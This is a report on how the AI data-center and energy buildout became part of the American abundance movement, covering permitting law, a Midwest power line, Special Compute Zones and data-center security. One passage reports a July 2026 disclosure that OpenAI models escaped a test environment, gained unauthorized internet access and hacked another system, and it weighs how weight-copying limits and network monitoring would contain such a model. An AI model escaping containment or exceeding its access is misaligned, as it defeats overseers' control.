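# The AI Data-Center and Energy Buildout as a Cause of the Abundance Movement

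## The abundance movement and electricity before the AI boom

The abundance movement is a loose coalition of American writers, think tanks, funders and politicians who hold that the United States builds too little housing, energy and infrastructure because too many rules and institutions can stop a project. Most are on the center-left, and some are on the right. They want fewer obstacles to building and a government that is better at it. Since 2024, many have also argued for new power plants and power lines because the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence will soon need a great deal of electricity.

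The new argument could crowd out concern about frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as large cyberattacks, help with weapons or loss of human control. People who treat AI mainly as a matter of electricity demand and productivity may put their attention, money and political effort into energy and growth, and leave less for those dangers. The rival claim, coexistence, is that the same people and institutions can and do support both the buildout and safety rules, meaning legal duties on AI developers such as testing their models and reporting incidents. Evidence for crowding out would be a funder, think tank or legislator who cut back on frontier risk after taking up energy, or who gave up a safety rule to get a power plant. Evidence for coexistence would be the same names on both kinds of work, with neither shrinking as the other grows. Testing either claim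 requires knowing what these people wanted from the electricity system before AI became part of the debate.

### Where the movement came from

In a September 2021 column, Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* gave the movement an early name, supply-side progressivism. *The Law of Energy Abundance* (Klass and Appel, 2025) traces the movement from that column. Klein complained that Democrats subsidize what people buy without removing the limits on its supply, so prices rise and access shrinks. For example, Klein wrote that sending every American a check to switch to renewable power would fail because the country had not built enough renewable capacity.

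Four months later, in January 2022, Derek Thompson of *The Atlantic* proposed an "abundance agenda", and the name stuck. The agenda was meant to combine the left's concern for human welfare, libertarians' attention to bad regulation and the right's interest in national greatness. Thompson started from the shortage of COVID-19 tests, and later listed the shortages of those years as masks, then tests, then vaccines, then cars and baby formula. He and Klein went on to co-write the 2025 book *Abundance*.

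The abundance movement drew on two older ones, pro-housing activism and progress studies. Pro-housing activists, who call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), had been fighting local zoning rules for years and had begun to win. Minneapolis ended single-family zoning in 2018, and Montana's Republican governor signed a set of statewide zoning reforms in 2023. Abundance advocates learned from the YIMBYs to look for veto points, the stages at which an agency, court, local board or group of residents can stop or delay a project. Progress studies is more academic. The economist Tyler Cowen and the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed it in 2019 as a field to study why science and technology advance faster in some times and places than in others.

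Members of the abundance movement agree on the veto points but disagree about the role of the state. In *A Conservative Law of Abundance?*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the law professor Nicholas Bagley divides the program into deregulation, public investment and state capacity, meaning the government's own ability to plan and carry things out. He expects deregulation to appeal more to Republicans, and state capacity and industrial policy more to Democrats. That leaves room for deals in principle, but Bagley sees conservative judges take up abundance themes when environmental groups are the ones suing, and wonders whether they will do so when their sympathies are less engaged. He has also urged progressives to loosen court oversight of agencies generally, and reports that few have embraced the idea.

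The movement is also split over fuel. Some members favor an "all-of-the-above" policy that includes new natural gas. Klass and Appel want the movement to back only carbon-free power, partly because environmental groups would otherwise fight it. Both splits matter for AI. For example, members who joined to make government more capable might be more open to a new regulator for AI companies than those who joined to shrink government.

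### How a large energy project wins approval

Abundance writers attack the 1970 National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) more than any other law. It applies when a project sits on federal land or water, needs a federal permit or takes federal money. In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, the Yale law professor Liscow (2025) describes its three levels of review. Agencies list the types of project that they expect to do no significant harm, and projects of those types get a categorical exclusion. If a project's effects are unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to an environmental impact statement, a full study of the project, its effects and the plausible alternatives. Impact statements are rare. Agencies finished about 142 a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with roughly 9,300 assessments a year over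 a similar period.

NEPA sets no limit on environmental damage. An agency may approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm properly, so lawsuits challenge the study. An opponent with a stake in the outcome can ask a federal court to set the approval aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious", and under hard-look review the judge examines the agency's whole record. If the agency missed a factor or explained a choice poorly, the court can send it back to redo the work, and construction usually waits. Agencies know this and write defensively. The average impact statement has grown from around 400 pages in the late 1970s to around 1,700 now, including appendixes.

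Besides NEPA, separate federal laws protect endangered species and historic places, and a project that fills a wetland needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Projects also need state and local approvals. Klass and Appel point out that these put electricity at a disadvantage to gas. The builder of an interstate gas pipeline can get both approval and the power to take private land from a single federal agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The builder of an interstate power line must seek them from every state on the route, each with its own standards and courts. Congress gave the commission limited backup authority over some lines in 2005, but lawsuits stalled it, and Congress widened it in 2021. Wind and solar farms on private land mostly need approval from counties and towns, which by the end of 2023 had adopted 395 restrictions severe enough to block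 such projects.

In 2023, Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews of two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. The permitting law of December 2026 changed NEPA again. The best-known case of the period went through its federal review before either set of changes took effect.

### Thirteen years for one power line

Cardinal-Hickory Creek is a 102-mile, 345-kilovolt transmission line from Dubuque County, Iowa, to Dane County, Wisconsin. It began in 2011 as one of seventeen lines in a plan by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the nonprofit that runs the grid in all or part of fifteen states. The plan was meant to let the region use 41 million megawatt-hours of wind energy a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opening Brief of Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2022).

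Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something makes or uses electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is power multiplied by time. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and a year has 8,760 hours, so a 1-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours. The 41 million megawatt-hours (41 terawatt-hours) of wind energy associated with MISO's seventeen-line program would run fewer than five such data centers for a year.

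The difficulty was that the line had to cross the Mississippi, and a federal wildlife refuge follows the river for 261 river miles. The three utilities behind the project first met with the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service about a crossing in April 2012. At the agency's request, they looked for ways around the refuge. After a three-year study that filled more than 400 pages, they concluded that the only two workable crossings were inside it.

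Nearly all the rest of the route lay on private land, most of it along existing roads, railways and power lines, so the federal role was small. The Rural Utilities Service, a lending agency in the Department of Agriculture, led the NEPA review because one of the utilities, Dairyland Power Cooperative, might ask it to help finance a 9 percent share. The agency published a draft impact statement in December 2018 and a final one, of more than 1,000 pages, in October 2019. It compared six versions of the line with building nothing.

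Wisconsin's utility regulators authorized their written order for the line on September 26, 2019, as the utilities announced in Dairyland Power Cooperative's *PSC approves issuance of written order for Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission Line Project* (2019). The Army Corps cleared the river crossing that November, and the Fish and Wildlife Service found it compatible with the refuge's purposes in December. Iowa approved its part of the line in May 2020, and the Service granted a right-of-way that September.

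Conservation groups sued in February 2021. The utilities started building anyway that April, according to ABC News' *Utilities complete transmission line linking Iowa and Wisconsin*. In August 2021, the Fish and Wildlife Service revoked its permit after discovering that it had relied on the wrong easement documents. By then, the utilities had proposed giving the refuge other land in exchange for ownership of the strip they needed. In January 2022, District Judge William Conley ruled that the impact statement had defined the project's purpose so narrowly that it excluded reasonable alternatives, and that the line could not cross the refuge even with a land swap. The federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the key parts of that ruling in July 2023 because the agencies had not yet made a final decision that a court could review, according to the summary in Justia's *Driftless Area Land Conservancy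 v. Rural Utilities Service* (2023).

By March 2024 only the last mile or so was missing, and the groups sued again. In their complaint, published by the Environmental Law & Policy Center as *NWRA V.R.U.S. Complaint* (2024), they noted that the court had called building right up to the edge of the refuge an "orchestrated train wreck". Conley kept the land swap blocked on April 26 (Tomich, *Court rejects utility plea to finish Midwest power line*, 2024), but the appeals court lifted the block within days. The parties exchanged the land on May 9, and the whole line went into service on September 26, 2024, according to Dairyland Power Cooperative's *Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission Line Energized* (2024). A year later Conley ruled for the government. He wrote that he was "sympathetic" to the argument that the utilities and agencies had found a loophole in refuge law, but that the groups had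 not shown that anyone broke the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies’ Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission Line Review Upheld* (2025).

The dates suggest that litigation caused only part of this line's delay, though Klass and Appel blame it for making the line the last of the seventeen to open and for contributing to a cost increase of more than $150 million. Seven of the thirteen years had passed before the government published a draft impact statement, and nobody had yet sued over the line. The lawsuits held up one mile of it. Dairyland had expected to finish building by the end of 2023, so the line opened perhaps a year late. The objections were not frivolous, since an agency withdrew its own permit and a judge found the review inadequate. The case clearly shows how many separate bodies had a chance to stop a line that crossed about a mile of refuge.

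### How much does permitting delay building?

One transmission line proves little, and both sides are more confident than the wider evidence warrants. Liscow puts the average time for an environmental impact statement at about four years, roughly a year longer than in the late 1990s. Any litigation comes after that. The median lawsuit takes 18 months if it fails on every point and two and a half years if it succeeds on at least one, and appeals add more time. In a companion essay, *The law and economics of permitting* (2025), Liscow writes that completed transmission lines usually take about a decade.

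The paperwork itself is cheap, and according to Liscow most of the cost comes from what builders do to avoid trouble, such as choosing more expensive routes, putting a highway underground with a park on top, or never proposing the project. Liscow concedes that quantitative evidence on NEPA's costs and benefits is limited and that it is hard to prove the law caused high American building costs, though the cost of a mile of interstate highway tripled in the years around its passage. Liscow also grants that the reviews have done some good. After 1970, cities were less likely to get the destructive inner-city highways that planners had drawn, though NEPA may not be the reason. These concessions carry more weight because Liscow is a fellow of the Institute for Progress, one of the movement's think tanks, as Statecraft's *What Is America’s Infrastructure Cost Problem?* discloses.

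The main objection is that few energy projects undergo a full environmental review. Klass and Appel cite the law professor David Adelman, who calls NEPA reform a "false choice". Between 2010 and 2021, fewer than 5 percent of wind and solar projects needed a comprehensive environmental review or a project-specific permit, and federal lawsuits involved only 21 wind projects, eight solar projects and 14 transmission lines. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* (2026) adds that the median time to complete an impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. The institute attributes delays mostly to inadequate budgets, too few expert staff and poor coordination between agencies. In a 2023 survey of wind and solar developers, 30 percent named local ordinances and community opposition as key reasons for canceled projects.

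Much of this is compatible with Liscow, who also wants more capable agencies and wrote about weak state capacity in an earlier paper, *State Capacity for Building Infrastructure* (2024). He and Adelman disagree mainly over what to count. Adelman's figures cannot include projects that developers never proposed because they feared a long review. They also count a solar farm and a transmission line as one project each, although dozens of wind and solar farms may depend on a single line. Fourteen lines in court over twelve years is few compared with all energy projects, but MISO's entire program had seventeen lines. Permitting therefore looks like a serious obstacle to long-distance transmission but a modest one for the typical solar farm, which more often has trouble with the county.

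Some obstacles have nothing to do with permits. In 2024, about 38 gigawatts of projects had permission to connect to the mid-Atlantic grid but had not been built. The grid's operator, PJM, blamed financing and supply chains as well as siting and permitting. Utilities also have an incentive to oppose new transmission lines that let cheap power from elsewhere compete with their own plants, and no reform of NEPA would change that. Klass and Appel cite Entergy, which lobbied lawmakers in Louisiana and Mississippi against a 320-mile line that would carry Texas wind power to areas where it runs gas plants.

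### Electricity as a climate problem

Almost everyone on both sides of this argument was talking about climate change. In 2022 Klein complained that NEPA and similar state laws made it almost impossible to build "green infrastructure at the speed we need". That September the Institute for Progress published an essay titled *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment*. In August 2023 its writers were still arguing that NEPA burdens clean energy most, because the country built its fossil-fuel system long ago but still has to build most of its clean-energy system. Thompson in 2022 criticized liberal states that say they care about the climate while closing nuclear plants and protesting solar projects.

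Abundance writers reasoned that clean power needs long transmission lines because the best wind and sunshine are far from cities. Long lines need many approvals, and each approval gives opponents a chance to block or delay the project. Those opponents were often environmentalists themselves. The Sierra Club and two allied groups spent years fighting a line to bring Quebec hydropower to New England, and Massachusetts customers will pay at least $512 million extra, largely because of delays from litigation. In the lawsuit over the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, clean-energy groups joined on the utilities' side. National electricity demand had barely grown in decades, so these writers focused on replacing coal and gas plants and hardly considered the needs of a large new customer.

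The campaign for permitting reform and transmission was under way before data centers played any real part in it, so its existence doesn't show that anyone gave up on frontier risk to pursue it. Evidence of crowding out has to come from what the same people took up or dropped once AI companies began asking for power. By October 2024, when six think tanks and advocacy groups held the first Abundance Conference, artificial intelligence was on the agenda with housing, energy and food production.

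## 2024 to early 2025, when energy help was tied to AI security

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that had spent 2022 and 2023 presenting permitting reform as a way to build clean energy, took up AI four months before that conference. Its three-part series *Compute in America* (2024) began on June 10, 2024. From the beginning, the series' goals were to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, power it with new energy technologies, and develop security technology to protect the resulting models.

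Brian Potter wrote the first part, on the engineering of data centers. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, a forecast in October 2024 and a policy plan in early 2025. Climate still mattered to them, but in the forecast for the Institute for Progress they led with other reasons to build in the United States. They argued that American companies would capture more of the profits, the government would have "meaningful oversight" of how companies develop powerful models, and American intelligence agencies could help protect those models from theft. The oversight argument starts from concern about the risks of frontier AI, although having data centers in the country only gives the government the chance to write safety rules.

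### Why the institute expected 5-gigawatt clusters

A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one task, such as training a model. Fist and Datta wrote that the computation used to train the most demanding models had grown roughly fivefold each year for about 15 years. A developer can keep up with that growth by running a cluster for longer, getting more work out of each chip, or building a bigger cluster. OpenAI did all three between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its cluster was only six times as powerful, because training lasted 95 days instead of 15 and the chips ran at 33 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 20.

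Fist and Datta argued that developers had nearly exhausted the alternatives to bigger clusters. Perfect use of existing chips would increase training compute by a factor of only about 2.5. Training runs could last up to about 14 months, 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's, before developers would do better to wait for improved chips and software. Together, these gains would provide 11 times as much compute, but fivefold annual growth would use that up in 18 months, and clusters would then have to grow. The largest cluster under construction in 2024 had around 100,000 specialized chips. The institute expected the largest in 2030 to have a million or more and to draw about 5 gigawatts. Press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a 5-gigawatt supercomputer for as early as 2028 supported this forecast.

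The conversion from chips to gigawatts is the least rigorous part of the forecast. NVIDIA's B200, then its newest AI chip, draws up to 1 kilowatt. With the institute's own allowances for servers and cooling, a million B200s would need closer to 2 gigawatts than 5, so the forecast requires either well over a million chips or chips that use more power.

A 5-gigawatt cluster running at full power all year would use 43.8 terawatt-hours, about as much as four million American households. At an average of 80 percent power, it would use 35 terawatt-hours. The institute expected American generation to grow by about 5 gigawatts a year, so one cluster could absorb a year's growth. The institute also compared 30 gigawatts of American growth by 2030 with 130 gigawatts of new AI demand, but the demand figure was worldwide and the highest of five estimates, while Goldman Sachs's estimate was 20 gigawatts.

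The price of this electricity hardly matters to the buyer. In the policy plan for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, NVIDIA's previous chip. Over a four-year life, that is $11,250 a year, compared with $552 a year for the power to run it. An owner with that much money in hardware wants it running day and night, and would rather pay extra for electricity than wait for it. AI companies therefore care a great deal about speed to power, which is how soon a data center can get the electricity it needs, and the government has some influence over it.

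### Why companies underinvest in security

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine its outputs. Training may take an enormous cluster, but someone who steals the weights can run the model at modest cost. Theft had begun to look like a practical problem by 2024. In 2023, a hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from an internal messaging system, and in March 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

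For the October forecast, Fist and Datta borrowed a scale from the research organization RAND. It runs from SL1, which can stop an amateur with $1,000, to SL5, which might stop a top government's most determined attack, backed by a budget of up to $1 billion. They proposed SL4 as the target for the next generation of clusters. That level should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states.

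Fist and Datta did not expect companies to secure their models adequately on their own, because of a market failure. A company that spends heavily to keep out Chinese state hackers can fall behind its rivals in the race to build the best model. If its model is stolen, much of the harm falls on the public and not on the company. Each company therefore spends less on security than would be best for the country, even if they would all prefer that everyone were secure. Fist and Datta proposed that the government offer companies faster access to energy in exchange for better security, instead of imposing a rule on all of them.

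### How a Special Compute Zone would work

Conditional help is government assistance with land, permits or power in return for security or safety commitments. In *Compute in America*, a May 2025 talk for the AI research organization FAR.AI, Datta (2025) said that if the government can offer faster and more certain energy development, "it can require adequate security in return." Datta's example of slow permitting was the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line.

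The plan begins with a White House "czar" for AI data centers, who would survey the country for sites for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Training does not have to happen near customers, so the zones could go wherever building is easiest. Candidates include federal land, existing nuclear sites, areas with good geothermal resources, and the 74 coal plants due to retire by the end of 2029, which already have grid connections. A shorter version, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, adds sunny areas for solar power. In it, Fist argues that concentrating on a few places means fewer parties have to agree.

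Inside a zone, companies would get three kinds of help:

- **Equipment.** The Defense Production Act lets a president move orders for national defense to the front of a supplier's queue. The czar would use it for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030.
- **Finance.** The same law allows federal loans and purchase agreements. Fist and Datta also wanted to release existing loan money earlier. The developer of a small nuclear reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before a federal loan pays out, because the environmental review must end first. New categorical exclusions would let agencies pay for design work, test drilling and early purchases in stages.
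- **Permits.** Agencies would use emergency procedures under NEPA, exemptions for national security, and a clause of the Defense Production Act that allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law".

The permit terms are the most aggressive part. Fist and Datta suggest that agencies might use the lending clause to waive NEPA for high-priority sites and even to override state and local zoning. They note, however, that projects under the act have always gone through NEPA review. Datta took a milder line in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview for a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, saying the aim was to streamline procedure and reduce lawsuits, not to escape environmental rules. Ben Della Rocca, who had worked on AI infrastructure at President Biden's National Security Council, warned in the same interview that an untested legal theory makes a lawsuit more likely.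 A court order could then halt the project.

In return, the companies that build, operate or use the data centers would have to defend their networks, hardware, supply chains and staff against the most sophisticated attackers. The plan sets existing standards as a minimum, including the Pentagon's highest certification level for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information. It acknowledges that no existing standard was written for this threat, so the government would help directly. Intelligence officers would advise companies, federal teams would stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses, and agencies would screen employees and monitor equipment shipments.

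Fist and Datta cite the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, as a model for enforcement. Companies that take its money must show how they will protect manufacturing secrets and research data. The Commerce Department can require regular reports, take back funds and impose penalties. This model suits loans better than the rest of the package, because an agency can demand its money back but can't easily take back a turbine that arrived two years early or revoke a permit for a plant that is already running. A contract could set fines for later failures, but Fist and Datta do not specify how large they would be or which agency would decide that a company had fallen short.

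### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. The order gave the secretaries of defense and energy until February 28 to each look for at least three sites on their departments' land where companies could build frontier AI data centers. It defines these as data centers able to develop models that roughly match or surpass the best of their time. Companies would compete for leases and aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

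Della Rocca, who helped write the order, told ChinaTalk that building on federal land avoids many state and local land-use permits. Fist replied that it also automatically triggers a NEPA review. To limit the delay, the order assigned staff to the reviews, called for one general study of data centers that later reviews could reuse, and set a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. It also directed the Energy Department to collect information on unbuilt clean power projects that already had grid-connection agreements, and to connect their owners with the companies that won leases.

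The energy terms were strict. A company had to obtain enough new clean power to match its data center's consumption hour by hour. This ruled out the looser annual accounting that lets a company count surplus solar power bought at noon against gas power used at midnight. Gas plants qualified only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Companies also had to pay for the environmental reviews and the transmission they needed, and pay market value for the land, so the government was offering them land and a faster schedule but no subsidy.

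The leases would also have required companies to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the security of model weights. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would have helped choose the standards. Companies would also have had to sign an agreement with the institute on joint research and evaluations of any model developed, run or stored at the site, to assess "national-security or other significant risks". The Pentagon had a year to write further rules, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on its sites.

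The evaluation duty went beyond anything in the zones plan, but it only required companies to cooperate. The lease terms include no test that a model must pass and give the institute no power to block a release. They also apply only to models at the federal site, so a company could avoid them by training its most worrying model on private land.

Fist and Datta also thought the order did too little about permits and turbine shortages, wrongly excluded ordinary gas plants, and set security requirements too weak to stop China from stealing American models. They asked President Trump to issue a new order to fix these problems. Trump revoked Biden's order that July.

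### The same zones without the clean-energy terms

When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, adopted the idea of Special Compute Zones, a term Biden's order had not used. It proposed an order "analogous" to Biden's that would drop the clean-energy and carbon-capture requirements and add the zones for clusters of 5 gigawatts or more on federal land. It also wanted exemptions from the main environmental laws on national-security grounds.

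The foundation's item on the zones does not mention security. An analogous order might have kept Biden's security and evaluation terms, since the foundation asked only to remove the energy terms, but it did not say so. It made its requests on frontier risk elsewhere in the document. It supported the AI Safety Institute, wanted developers of the most advanced models to disclose information to the government, with reporting requirements based on a model's abilities, and proposed an operations center to monitor frontier AI around the clock.

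| Plan | What it gives | What it demands | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, Special Compute Zones | Faster permits, loans, priority for turbines and transformers; gas allowed | Security against state-backed hackers; cooperation with federal security agencies | Reports, repayment and penalties, on the CHIPS model |
| Biden's Order 14141 | Leases on federal land, faster federal permits, help with grid connections | New clean power matched hourly; payment of all costs; security standards; an agreement on model evaluations | Lease terms; penalties in later hardware rules |
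| Foundation for American Innovation | Zones on federal land, environmental exemptions, loans, equipment priority | No clean power; no security condition stated for the zones; disclosure by frontier developers as a separate rule | Not stated |

None of these proposals gave up a safety rule to get power plants built. Fist and Datta thought Biden's security terms were too weak, and the foundation asked for a reporting duty while otherwise opposing "unnecessary regulation". The combination of energy help and security may last longer when security is a condition of a permit, because a company then cannot have one without the other, than when the two are separate recommendations and an administration can adopt the buildout and ignore the rest.

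The idea of using federal land to raise security outlived Biden's term. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* reports that the Energy Department identified 16 sites for data centers. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, responded to the department's request for advice with *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which recommends quicker environmental review and security controls stricter than commercial standards.

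### Which dangers better security reduces

Stronger data-center security mainly protects against theft and sabotage. Theft is dangerous as well as commercially harmful, because a foreign government or criminal group with its own copy of a model's weights can remove the company's safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and cutting off customers who make them. Fist told ChinaTalk that companies were building models they believed could soon carry out massive cyberattacks on their own.

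Fist thought thieves would probably get the models eventually, but hoped to delay them long enough for American companies to use the models first for research and cyber defense. Fist admitted to "some hand-waving in this theory of victory". The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that as computing gets cheaper, the same abilities will appear in models that anyone can download, which is a reason to expect the head start to be short.

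Physical security does much less to protect against a model that misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, gained unauthorized internet access and hacked into another system. CNAS calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. Some of the same controls would help. For example, limits on who can copy weights also make it harder for a model to copy itself, and close network monitoring may catch traffic in either direction. But the zones plan describes threats from foreign hackers and disloyal employees, and a company could meet every standard in the plan without testing whether its model follows instructions.

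The plan does even less to address misuse by customers. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon is using the product as any customer can and doesn't need to steal anything. Reducing that risk takes testing before release, refusals that hold up when users try to get around them, and some knowledge of who the customers are. The evaluation agreement in Biden's order could have produced evidence on both misuse and misbehavior, and it was arguably more valuable than the security standards for addressing frontier risk as a whole.

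### Whether companies would take the deal

A company should accept the security conditions if the time it gains is worth more than they cost. By the institute's figures, a million H100-class chips would cost about $11 billion a year, so every month they waited for power would waste more than $900 million. A zone that delivered electricity six months sooner could save a company enough to pay for a lot of security.

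The cost of the security is harder to estimate. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that the country's AI data centers need to spend an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That would be cheap, but the group cites only a commercial guide to construction costs and is mostly concerned with keeping data centers running. Companies may worry more about the effect on their research. Strict controls slow down researchers, and Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, objected that counterintelligence checks on every new AI researcher would ruin laboratories that depend on Chinese citizens.

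Companies also had other ways to build. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were already in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and American projects moved faster than those in most other countries. Elon Musk's company xAI had opened a data center in Tennessee with around 14 portable gas turbines. In July 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended using federal land "alongside private lands". OpenAI, however, sought federal support by taking a plan for a 5-gigawatt data center to the White House, DatacenterDynamics reported.

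The offer is strongest where only the government can provide what a company lacks. Priority for turbines is the best example, since no private buyer can order a manufacturer to put other customers second. It also does the most harm to everyone else, because moving a data center up the queue delays a turbine for some utility. Land is a weaker offer because companies can build on private land instead, and each condition on federal land makes that more attractive. Biden's terms weakened it further by attaching clean power, labor standards and American-made chips to the lease along with security. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls for adding public ownership of any data center on federal land, and local approval of those that draw on local water or power lines.

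A deeper problem with a voluntary deal is that the companies most likely to accept it already take security seriously, so they give up the least. A reckless rival can stay out, build with its own gas turbines and keep whatever speed it gains by spending less on security. The market failure that Fist and Datta describe then remains, unless the federal help is valuable enough that even reckless companies accept the deal.

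Power was scarcer by 2026, which should have given the federal government more bargaining power. The American Security Project reports that an estimated 60 percent of the data-center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled as of May. But it also notes that states control local distribution networks, utility rates and zoning, so the federal government cannot bargain by offering relief from many of the delays that companies most want to escape.

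Like the zones, the group's own June 2026 proposal combines faster permits for power with stronger security at data centers, but it does not make the permits conditional on the security. The government would classify AI data centers as critical infrastructure, set minimum standards for cyber and physical security, and require reports of serious incidents. Because the standards would apply across the industry, a reckless rival could no longer gain an advantage by turning down federal help. But the government would have to be willing to write them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called in July 2025 for high-security standards for data centers that serve the military and intelligence agencies, and according to the American Security Project, nobody had produced them eleven months later.

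## 2025, when AI became part of the abundance program

Until early 2025, the case for AI data centers came mostly from policy specialists writing for officials. That March, Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) introduced the abundance movement to the wider public. In the bestseller's vision of 2050, AI helps make Americans rich. By the end of the year, AI was a major topic on the movement's conference program, and the White House had adopted faster permitting for data centers without the security and testing conditions Biden had attached.

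### AI in the book's opening pages

*Abundance* begins with an ordinary day in 2050. The country has renewable power everywhere, cheap desalinated water, farms in skyscrapers and pills made in orbit that reverse aging, as Konstantinou recounts in *Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, Strangers in a Strange Land*, a review for the magazine *ARC*. AI lets most people finish what used to be a week's work in a few days without losing pay. Klein and Thompson reason that everyone gets part of the profits because AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", in a passage that the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, quotes in *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025). They attribute lower poverty and shorter workweeks to AI together with "labor rights, and economic reforms", in a sentence quoted in 48 Hills' *The hot new book 'Abundance' is just more neoliberal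 tech bro porn* (2025).

Klein had a political reason for giving technology such a large part in the book. He told the podcaster Scott Galloway that one aim was to repair a "dysfunctional relationship that has emerged between liberals and technology". At WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats, the panel moderator Marshall Kosloff said that Klein had written his share of the book to bring progressives and Silicon Valley back together. Thompson nodded, according to the Revolving Door Project.

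Reviewers' main complaint is that the book doesn't explain how the country would reach the 2050 it describes. Konstantinou asks what people will do for a living if AI does most of their work, and notes that Klein and Thompson support unions but offer no plan to reverse organized labor's six-decade decline. In *"Abundance" is a book for an alternate timeline*, Karpf writes that Klein and Thompson mostly avoid the question of how to stop the owners of capital from ruining everything.

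The opening also leaves out frontier AI risks, such as stolen models, AI-assisted weapons and systems that their owners can't control. This omission is weak evidence of what Klein and Thompson believe, because they were describing a success. Thompson told an audience in Chicago that the scene shows the world "if we got everything right", according to Chicago Humanities' *Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson Wonder What You Will Build*. But someone who read only the opening would have no reason to think that getting everything right includes safety rules for AI.

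### From cheap power to shared gains

The opening pages depend on an economic argument that cheap power leads to more computing, then to better AI, higher output and finally gains that everyone shares. As of 2026, the evidence is good for the early steps and poor for the later ones.

A shortage of power limits computing. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) predicted that a lack of infrastructure might start to hold back American AI significantly by 2028. A large share of planned data-center capacity had stalled by May 2026, which fits that prediction. But starting the argument with "cheap power" is slightly misleading, because AI companies care more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price.

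Anthropic reported that models' abilities "continue to grow predictably" as developers use more computing and energy to train them. The company has an interest in saying so, but the record since GPT-3 supports it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had argued in June 2025 that building ever-larger systems was a choice. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which performed about as well as leading American models with far less computing, and suggested that progress from scale might be slowing. Models have improved very quickly since then, which counts against the suggestion of a slowdown. The institute's point about efficiency has held up better, since improved methods also make models more capable. But greater efficiency may not reduce the demand for power. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted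 that more efficient AI would lead to "exponentially more demand".

**Better AI and higher output.** The main objection here came from the Trump administration. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials wrote that the bottleneck was not necessarily the available models but "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organizations. If that is right, another power plant will do little for output until hospitals and other employers change how they work. Officials also asked agencies to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, which suggests they did not yet have good figures. By 2026, AI had clearly changed some kinds of work, above all programming, but faster work on one task raises total output only if the steps around it also speed up.

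In the plan, officials blamed slow adoption on distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that doesn't know whether a system is safe may reasonably wait to use it. Some safety rules could therefore speed adoption and raise productivity, which would give people who care only about growth a reason to support them.

**Higher output and shared gains.** The book gives a moral reason for sharing AI's profits but no mechanism. The Revolving Door Project objected in October 2025 that the industry was losing money, so there were no profits to share, and asked how anyone would persuade the companies to hand them over. The question about persuasion is a good one, though losses in 2025 are weak evidence about profits in 2050. Konstantinou notes that earlier automation brought large productivity gains while wages stagnated and labor received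 a smaller share of income. Faster permits can't change that, so the last step needs policies from outside the movement's energy program. Possible policies include taxes, public ownership and stronger unions.

### AI on the movement's program

Inclusive Abundance, which does much of the movement's organizing, named AI as one of five core policy areas in its "Abundance Landscape" report, according to *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a critical article published in The New Republic in early 2026. Public transit, a favorite example in abundance writing, was not on the list, though the group promised to add it in 2026. The report's energy chapter also listed AI among the "opportunities" for policy because it would need "a tremendous amount of energy".

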